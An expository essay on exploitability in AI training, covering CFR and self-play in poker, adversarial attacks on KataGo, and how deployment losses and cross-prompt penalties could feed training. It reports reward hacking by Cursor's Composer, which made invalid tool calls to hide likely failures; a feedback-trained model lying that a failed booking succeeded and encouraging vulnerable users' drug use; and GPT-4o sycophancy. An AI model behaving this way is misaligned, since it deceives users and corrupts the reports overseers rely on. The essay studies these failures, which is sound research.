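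Experiments that interrupt agents at work suggest that many detours are avoidable. Liu and colleagues took 86 tasks on which agents had repeatedly got stuck or skipped important stages, and added a monitor that warned the agents and sometimes reversed their last action. The problems disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the agents solved more of the tasks. At Meta, Nanda and colleagues gave agents reminders, which cut token use per session by 5.3%. Both methods changed what the agent saw but not its parameters, so they show that there is waste for training to remove, but not that penalizing it would remove it.

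A penalty on tokens could also harm reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that attempts that happened to run long were less coherent, but giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a larger budget may give a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. If so, a penalty that shortened all reasoning equally could remove some of those corrections along with the loops.

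## Self-play and exploitability in poker and other games

In a two-player game such as poker or Go, the opponent gains whatever the player loses, so an opponent that learns to win also learns to find the player's weaknesses. This makes such games the clearest case of training that supplies an exploiter, whereas nobody gains when a coding agent wastes its steps. Developers usually create the opponent in these games through *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself.

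### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a draw scores 0. A player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent | Player's average result | What rock, paper and scissors would each earn |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | −0.25 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0, +1, −1 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | +1, −1, 0 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

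An opponent can do no better than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. In games that favour one side, exploitability is only what the best opponent gains beyond the result of perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves earn 0 on average against an opponent that mixes them equally, so the average policy gradient is zero and a player's preference for rock can last indefinitely. An opponent that always plays rock also breaks even against this player, but training against it would push the player towards paper.

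Training against an exploiter can also make a player more exploitable. A player that meets only the paper opponent will eventually choose scissors every time, which raises its exploitability from 0.25 to 1 because rock then beats it every round. The only strategy with zero exploitability is to play each move a third of the time. When both players do this, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

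### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a method that finds near-equilibrium strategies in large games by minimizing *regret*. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action in every round so far, if the opponent's moves had stayed the same.

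Suppose the player opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 1 point more and scissors 2 more. Under *regret matching*, the player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

| After round | Moves | Total regret for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
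| 2 | Scissors loses to rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

When both players learn like this, their current strategies may never settle, because each keeps reacting to the other. The method therefore returns each player's *average strategy* over all the rounds.

If both players have low regret, these average strategies are hard to exploit. Suppose the first player earned u per round on average, so the second earned −u, and neither has an average regret above ε. Because the first player's regret is at most ε, no fixed strategy would have earned more than u + ε per round against the second player's moves. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against those moves as against the second player's average strategy, so no strategy can earn more than u + ε against it.

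Let v be what the first player would earn under perfect play by both sides. Perfect play earns at least v against any opponent, so v can't exceed u + ε. The second player's low regret similarly means that no opponent can push the first player's average strategy below u − ε. Therefore

worst result of the average strategy ≥ u − ε ≥ v − 2ε

and its exploitability is at most 2ε. If both average regrets are below 0.01 points per round, a perfect opponent gains less than 0.02. The proof depends on the second player earning exactly −u, which is true only in a two-player zero-sum game.

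Poker adds hidden cards. A player must act in the same way in all the situations it can't tell apart, which together form an *information set*. This is what a context is for a language model. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps separate regrets for each information set and combines them in three steps:

1. For each action, calculate what the player would earn by taking it there and then following its current strategy.
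2. Weight the difference from the current strategy's result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there, leaving out the player's own choices.
3. Add this to the action's total regret, and use regret matching to set the next strategy.

The weighting is *counterfactual* because it assumes that the player tried to reach that point. If a player never raises with a weak hand, ordinary policy-gradient training has no games that show what to do after such a raise, but CFR still calculates regrets for the decisions that follow it.

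Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. Correcting one information set at a time therefore makes the whole strategy less exploitable, because each action's value reflects the rest of the game. Their limit on average regret falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

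Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. They reduced this to 1.65 × 10¹² by treating similar hands as identical. After two billion rounds of training, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. But they measured this only within the simplified game, so an opponent who distinguished between hands that the program treated as identical might have won more.

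Measuring exploitability in the full game requires finding a *best response*, the strategy that wins most against a given player. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011) that the usual way to find one is to go through the entire game tree, which takes a great deal of computation in large games.

### The poker programs

In 2017, the program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have. Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player version in 2019. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, variants of CFR that sample parts of the game tree produced a "blueprint" strategy for both programs. The programs could then solve smaller parts of the game in more detail during play. Later systems such as ReBeL (2020) trained neural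 networks through self-play to guide search during play.

Pluribus lacked the kind of theoretical guarantee that applies to two players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three show heads, nobody pays and nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium and everyone has zero regret. But if the other two players switch to tails, a player who keeps showing heads loses 2 points every round. All tails is also an equilibrium, so the player loses even though everyone is following an equilibrium strategy.

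Training can still make a player harder to exploit in such games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a program called Solly to play a simplified three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The researchers then trained new agents against frozen copies of Solly. These agents won about 1 point per round against an early copy, but less against copies that had more self-play training. Their winnings are only a lower bound on how much Solly can lose, because a better agent might win more.

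### How self-play can cycle

In its simplest form, self-play trains a program to beat its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every round but loses to the one before that, and exploitability stays at 1.

Fictitious play avoids this by training against the average of the opponent's past strategies. But when a program practises against its whole past, many of those opponents are too weak or too strong for it to learn much from them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that samples the more challenging ones more often. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) plays against a league of strong opponents, its own past versions and deliberately weak players. The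 weak players are there so that it also learns to exploit mistakes, which an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to do.

These methods perform very differently in practice. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and twelve information sets, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that fictitious play stopped improving at an exploitability of 0.33, while two versions of CFR got below 0.01. *GARIP* (2026) reports 0.043 for fictitious play in the same game, so implementation details seem to matter.

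Training against a larger pool of opponents helps but may not be enough to prevent exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed experimentally that policies trained against a population of opponents were usually harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained exploiter still eventually won more than half the time against every policy.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go seems like a good test of whether self-play removes weaknesses, because its rules are fixed, the best programs play far better than humans, and they have played enormous numbers of games against themselves. KataGo, one of the strongest, is an open-source program that uses a neural network to search possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in *visits*. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

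In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search.

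The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a second adversary. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

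The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo was highly exploitable for years after its public release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either trick. They expect self-play to find and correct easy exploits, but it had missed these two.

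KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training, at first in 0.08% of self-play games and later in a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the improved program and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Where a result in the table has a specific search setting, the number in brackets is KataGo's visits per move.

| Defence | Attack's win rate before | Same attack afterwards | New or retrained attack |
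|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing early | 99.9% (no search) | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 97.3% (4,096) | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More of the same training, December 2023 network | 97.3% (4,096) | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% (4,096) | Low single digits | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| A different network architecture | 97% (4,096), old architecture | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

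Search makes KataGo harder to beat, so win rates at different numbers of visits aren't directly comparable. The old attack won 0 of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits, so the defence against it was very effective. Tseng and colleagues raised the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network from 0% back to as much as 92%. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, gives a win rate of 27% at 65,536 visits.

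Most of the new attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The developers then added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

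The nine-round defence trained an attacker and a defender in turn. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. That attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made exploitation harder. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them.

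The different architecture was a vision transformer, which combines information from across the board differently from KataGo's usual network. It had the same weakness, so the usual architecture can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may never try the moves that would expose the blind spots. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks could still make a Go program fully robust.

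### Language models that play themselves

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested language models without special training, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. It found that none came close to equilibrium play, although some of the larger models did well against opponents with weaknesses.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and the rules decide the winner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training subtracts an average from each score, as group-relative methods do, but it keeps a separate average for each role in each game because one role often has an advantage, such as moving first. The two players' rewards always sum to zero, so training has to improve each role's result separately.

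Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base through self-play to improve its general reasoning, and its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Late in training, the self-play model won 50.9% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Another model, trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games against Gemini to winning 62.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this rise as the model learning to exploit a fixed opponent.

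Neither win rate measures exploitability. A model can win only as often as a recent version of itself because both have the same blind spot, and a high win rate against Gemini shows only that the model can beat Gemini. To measure exploitability, researchers would have to freeze the model and train a new opponent against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) greatly increased the number of games. A language model wrote new ones, and automatic checks rejected those that broke their own specification, which left 336 game variants. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on a larger model's games raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. More varied games give a model more situations in which to make mistakes, but its opponent is still a copy of itself.

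Developers can also penalize exploitability directly. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) trained language models with a penalty for how much an opponent could exploit them. The trained models had no measured exploitability in Kuhn poker. Models trained on payoff alone could earn more in some games but were easier to exploit, because a strategy can do very well against the opponents in training and badly against others.

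Safety researchers use a similar competition to train models to refuse harmful requests. One model learns to find prompts that get past a second model's safeguards, while the second learns to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), training against an attacker that kept learning improved safety by a further 17.33% compared with training against a fixed one. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that self-play also improved the robustness of defenders held out for testing.

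These attackers can also get stuck on a few methods. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026), the attacker's prompts became less varied during training. *GPT-Red* used several defenders partly because this produced more varied attacks than a single defender. A defender may look robust at the end of such a run because the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attacks.

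Some language models train by self-play without a game with fixed rules. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), for instance, one model sets difficult tasks and attempts them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the problems in such training soon stop becoming more varied, and suggests this is because ordinary language lacks the checks that games provide. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), the problems can also cycle between types from one round to the next.

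### How far the analogy goes

A player can be exploitable without having inconsistent preferences. The player who favours rock always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, but its strategy is unbalanced. KataGo misjudged whether its stones were safe. In both cases, the rules fix the value of each result, and an exploiter exposes a weakness in the player's strategy for getting good results. Strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do, but this doesn't imply that anyone who uses them has cyclic preferences.

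Negotiation games come closer to a money pump because players exchange goods. Suppose wood and wheat are each worth 5 points to a player under the rules, but the player gives the opponent a point to swap wood for wheat and another to swap back. The opponent gains 2 points, so training can reward it for offering both trades. But when the reward records only wins, draws and losses, as in *SPIRAL*, the swaps lower the player's reward only if they change the result. Winning by a smaller margin earns the same reward.

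Even if training removes these swaps, the model has learned to trade according to values that the rules assigned, and the next game may assign different ones. A model could trade perfectly in every such game and still choose among holiday plans in a cycle, because no rule gives the plans a value and no opponent profits from its choices.

CFR also searches for weaknesses much more thoroughly than most training can. It keeps a regret for every action at every information set, so its guarantee doesn't depend on an opponent happening to try the move that exploits a weakness. This works only when a program can list or systematically sample the situations in the game, which nobody can do for all the conversations a language model might have. Language-model training has to rely on the opponents it samples, as KataGo's training did.

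Opponents in self-play also stay within the rules of the training game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained adversaries that could remove some of a poker agent's legal actions. Agents trained through self-play did badly, and further training didn't restore their performance. Ordinary self-play could not have exposed this weakness, because no opponent could remove an action.

In a game, an opponent benefits from finding a weakness, but most language-model training has no equivalent incentive. A rater who scores one reply gains nothing by discovering that it contradicts another. To create that incentive, developers would have to add an opponent, such as a learned trader rewarded for finding inconsistent credences.

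## How exploitation in deployment can reach training

Developers don't have to create an opponent for a deployed model, because some of the people it deals with already gain from its mistakes. But a loss in deployment changes the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) only if someone records the loss and a later update uses the record. If the loss comes from conflicting choices, the record has to contain all of them.

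| Route to the weights | Who records the loss | Delay before an update | Are the conflicting choices in one record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down | The user, if the user notices it | Often months | Only if they fall in one conversation |
| Tests between two versions of a model | The developer's usage statistics | Until the test ends | No, the test compares averages over many users |
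| Online reinforcement learning, which trains on live use | The product, from what users do next | Hours | Rarely, since a score usually covers one suggestion or edit |
| New training tasks written after an incident | Staff who hear about the incident | Until the next training run | Yes, if staff include them |
| Saved sessions reused as training data | The developer's software | Until the next training run | Only if the developer links the sessions |
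| Continual learning, in which the weights keep changing throughout use | The software around the model | Could be short | Depends on what the software keeps |

### A shop that sold at a loss

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose products and set prices, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes. It gave away a tungsten cube and sold others at a loss.

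Most of these losses came from gullibility or missing information. The model quoted prices for the cubes without looking up their cost, a mistake that an agent with consistent preferences could also make. The discount codes are a more likely example of inconsistent preferences. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. The model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, though, since Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties.

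Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a longer trial with newer models. Employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price, again exploiting ignorance of prices. Choices conflicted after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Refusing a $5 discount and then approving a $5 credit for the same complaint treats the same money differently, although some of the refunds may have been deserved.

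Anthropic dealt with the losses mainly through tools and instructions. It showed the agent what the shop had paid for each item and told it to check costs before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare, though the newer models may also have helped. Anthropic had not trained a model specifically for shopkeeping, and in its first report it mentioned reinforcement learning only as a future possibility. So the shop became harder to exploit without any reported training aimed at the weakness.

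In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded with each other on behalf of 69 employees, buying and selling their belongings. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. A Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, and in another run an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65.

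This was weak bargaining rather than inconsistency, because a different model set each price. Anthropic also hadn't made the market especially adversarial. But the participants' ratings are relevant to training because they barely differed between the models. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Anthropic's account of the findings doesn't describe any training on these ratings, and an update based on them would have had almost no information about who had lost money.

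### Ratings and tests between versions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot trained at Meta partly on the heart reactions that users leave on its replies. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a reply, the prompt before it and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. That input has room for three bad swaps from the same conversation, but it would not include a swap from another day's conversation.

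The label also reflects how the user felt, regardless of who lost money. A customer who has just talked a shop assistant into giving them a free tungsten cube has good reason to leave a heart. Training on hearts would then reinforce the giveaway, even though the shop lost money.

In a live test, the version that Han and colleagues trained hardest on this signal received 28% more hearts. Optimizing for hearts also produced replies that repeatedly ended with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation.

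A user's rating can take months to affect a model. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The new version flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI thinks several changes contributed to this, including the ratings. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

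OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who had seemed to like it. Such a test compares two versions by their average ratings and usage. It works like the outer loop of population-based training, since developers can keep whichever version does better over a period longer than one conversation. A user who loses money over several sessions may stop using the product, which lowers that version's average usage even if nobody links the sessions.

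However, rare losses would disappear in the noise. Suppose each version has a million users, 40% of whom normally stay, and a money pump drives away one user in 10,000. Since 40% of those users would have stayed, the share that stays falls by 0.004 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the versions is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6/1,000,000) ≈ 0.07 percentage points

or about 17 times the effect. A test could detect exploitation on this scale only with far more users or a more direct measure, such as money lost.

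### Live training of coding assistants

Companies that make coding tools have described much faster updates. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

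0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Under this simplified reward, a model can earn points for contradicting itself. Suppose it suggests renaming a variable on Monday and restoring the old name on Tuesday, and the programmer accepts both. The model earns 1.5 points, and the code ends up as it was. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size, but a score for each suggestion could still penalize the reversal only if it depended in some way on the earlier suggestion.

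Cursor also updates its coding agent, Composer, from live use, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users usually react within an hour of an edit. In a test comparing versions, the updated agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Measuring whether an edit stays is useful here because Tuesday's reversal would count against Monday's edit if the software kept checking for long enough.

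Rules about what to record can also hide losses. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the reward again. A trading agent could learn something similar if developers scored only completed trades.

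### Incidents that lead to new training

Cursor's staff corrected these problems because they were watching the product. In other cases, developers depend on somebody telling them about the problem. KataGo's developers could add the ring attack to its training because the attackers were researchers who published their method. But someone who earns money from a trading agent's inconsistency would lose that income by reporting the problem.

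A public incident is easier to notice. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X, Elon Musk called it "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to CBS News. Musk was again describing gullibility. xAI said in a statement that its millions of users helped it find where training could be improved. It didn't say what training followed, so readers can't tell whether the new examples covered one reply at a time or longer exchanges.

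After an incident, staff can write a training task that includes every choice that contributed to it. For the shop, one task could cover both the decision to end discount codes and the decision about a customer's request for one three days later. But staff would need to notice that the two decisions conflict, even though each might look reasonable in its own log.

### Learning across sessions

Chatbots generally don't update their weights during a conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a model it did a good job, which leaves the weights unchanged. One obstacle to updating them is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, gives a commercial reason in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He says fixed weights help people trust a model,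 because what worked yesterday should work today.

Meta and Cursor have both trained on the experience their models gain in use, so *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is too sweeping when it argues that AI companies are wasting that experience. The essay is more convincing about slow outcomes. A business decision may take months to succeed or fail, and developers can't rerun those months a thousand times to find out which choice mattered.

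Several research systems from 2026 save sessions and train on them later. *CLaaS* (2026) stores an agent's live sessions in a replay buffer and updates the weights in the background. The buffer could hold two conflicting sessions, but training would still need a score that depends on both to penalize the conflict.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, come closer to comparing sessions. Their method has two steps:

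1. The model reads saved sessions one at a time and writes down general lessons. When it reads each new session, it can also see its lessons from the earlier ones.
2. Training adjusts the model so that, without the lessons in its context, it responds as the original model does with them.

The second step needs no reward because it minimizes the average difference between the two models' next-token probabilities. A lesson that combines several sessions can therefore change the weights even if none of those sessions had a score.

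Suppose an agent pays to swap A for C in one session, C for B in the next, and B for A in a third. The model's input never contains the three sessions together. The loop is visible in the third session if the lessons so far include the facts that the agent began with A and has already paid two cents. If they include only that customers like quick trades, training could make the loop more common. Dong and colleagues also add new lessons after the old ones and cut off whatever exceeds a fixed length, so in a long history the lessons from the latest trades could be lost. They tested the method on two small grid puzzles, and success improved over successive rounds, but the puzzles involved no trading.

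Agents can also learn while their weights stay frozen, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that the feedback they receive in ordinary work is enough for this. A saved note such as "don't reopen the discount scheme" might stop the shop's losses, but the weights would keep the old tendency, and it could return in another shop without the note. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests combining saved experience with weight updates, because reinforcement learning can improve how agents use that experience.

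### Feedback that rewards manipulation

Training on users' approval can make a model exploit its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models or by copies of the same model.

In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave lower ratings when the model admitted the error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. A real traveller might discover the lie only at the airport, long after rating the conversation highly.

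In another setting, users described harmful temptations, such as drug use. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging them, and the researchers gave these users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The clues in their backgrounds probably made these users easier to identify than real vulnerable users would be, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does.

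The model's advice to the two groups fits a single ranking in which more approval is always better, although it looks inconsistent when judged by the user's health. Training had made the model more consistent about getting approval, and this harmed the people it was advising.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing safety examples into the training, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better in some settings, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

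### The record a developer would need

A money pump can run across several sessions, as when an assistant makes the trades for one user over a week. Training can penalize it only if a developer links those sessions.

| Session | Trade | Fee | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A for C | 1 cent | Thumbs-up |
| Wednesday | C for B | 1 cent | Thumbs-up |
| Friday | B for A | 1 cent | Thumbs-up |

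If the developer knew that A, B and C were equally valuable, they could penalize the trades just by subtracting the fee from each session's reward. But here the only measure of value is the user's rating, and the user rates each swap as worth the fee. The developer can recognize the user's loss only by seeing that the user has A again and three cents less.

The record would therefore need an account identifier that stays the same across sessions, the user's goods and money before and after each trade, the options and prices on offer, and the version of the model that made the choice. It should also show what the user asked for and what the other party claimed. Someone who sells a coat in spring and buys another in autumn may have needed the money in between, and a trader who lied about C's quality took advantage of the assistant's reliance on false information. Neither case calls for a correction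 to the assistant's ranking of A, B and C.

Datawizz (2026), a company that sells software for training on live use, describes a simple version of such a link in a press release. If a customer reopens a support ticket, the software treats this as a negative outcome, so a later event can count against an earlier answer. The company gives no results.

Fast updates make linking the trades harder. Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 19 new versions between Monday and the same time on Friday, so a different model may have made each trade. The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained made the choices, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that training on an older model's choices makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If the user had switched to another company's assistant on Wednesday, neither company would have the whole record. With a complete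 record, the developer could rebuild the week as a single training task, offer the current model the same three trades, and give one score for what the user has at the end.

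## Training objectives that compare a model's answers across prompts

Developers don't have to wait for a trader to turn up, or build a task that contains every conflicting choice. They can add a term to the loss that depends on the model's answers to two or more prompts at once:

L(θ) + λC(θ)

L is the ordinary loss, C measures how badly the answers conflict, and λ (lambda) sets how much the conflict counts. A loss with a term like C is called a *cross-prompt objective*.

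For the two weather questions, C could be (p + q − 1)², where p is the credence in rain and q the credence in no rain. Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p + q − 1), so the correction to one answer depends on the other. When p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, the derivative with respect to each is 0.4, so this term lowers both credences whether or not it rains.

### Traders with limited computing power

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which no trader in a very large class can exploit an agent's credences. It focuses on credences about mathematics, where the usual standard of coherence is too strict. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as confident in a claim as in any statement that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be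 as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited which traders count. Each day, a reasoner sets a price for every mathematical sentence, and traders can buy or sell shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true. A trader counts only if a program can work out its trades in a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

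Suppose a program prints one number, and the reasoner gives a credence of 1 both to "it prints 0" and to "it prints 1". A trader can sell one share in each claim for $2 in total and pay out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid it, even for programs it hasn't had time to run. But it may make the mistake many times first, and its credences become fully coherent only in the limit.

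*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that for any process that proves theorems over time, a computer can generate credences that meet this standard. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and has poor guarantees about how quickly it improves.

The standard covers every efficient trader, whether or not it ever appears. A training run can't check that many traders, so developers have to choose which trades to penalize.

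### Penalties for inconsistent credences and purchases

Andrews proposes penalties that developers can calculate from a model's answers alone, without knowing which answers are right. For credences p₁, …, p_n in n events, the penalty is

L(p) = max_b min_ω Σ_i b_i × (1_i(ω) − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Here b_i is the number of shares a bettor buys in event i, with a negative number meaning a sale, and 1_i(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The bettor looks for the trades with the highest worst-case profit, and the limit on total stakes prevents the bettor from raising that profit just by betting more. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly.

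In Goldstein's example, a model that picks its most likely estimates has credences of 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in "A or B", where A and B can't both happen.

| Trade | Profit if A happens | Profit if B happens | Profit if neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell A at $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| Sell B at $0.40 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Buy "A or B" at $0.30 | +$0.70 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
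| Total | +$0.40 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |

The bettor trades three shares, so L(p) is 0.40/3 ≈ 0.133. If all three credences move the same distance, up or down, this is also the smallest distance that makes them consistent, at 0.167, 0.267 and 0.433. Training would lower the two credences at which the bettor sells and raise the one at which it buys.

L(p) is zero exactly when the credences are coherent, by the Dutch book theorem and its converse. When L(p) is zero, no other test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

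For purchases, Andrews uses the *critical cost efficiency index*, which the economist Sydney Afriat introduced in 1973. The shopper in the first section chose between two baskets at two sets of prices. Each time, the chosen basket cost $5 and the other would have cost $4, so the first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite.

The index is the largest number e between 0 and 1 at which the choices pass the test when each $5 budget is multiplied by e. At e = 0.9, each budget is $4.50, which is still more than the rejected basket costs, so the choices conflict. At e = 0.8, each budget is $4, exactly the cost of the rejected basket, and the test no longer counts a contradiction. The index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

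The index can miss a conflict when the rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random makes such ties almost impossible. Economists have also measured how much money a trader could extract from inconsistent purchases. That measure detects every conflict, but it can jump when a basket changes slightly, which is a disadvantage for training a model in small steps.

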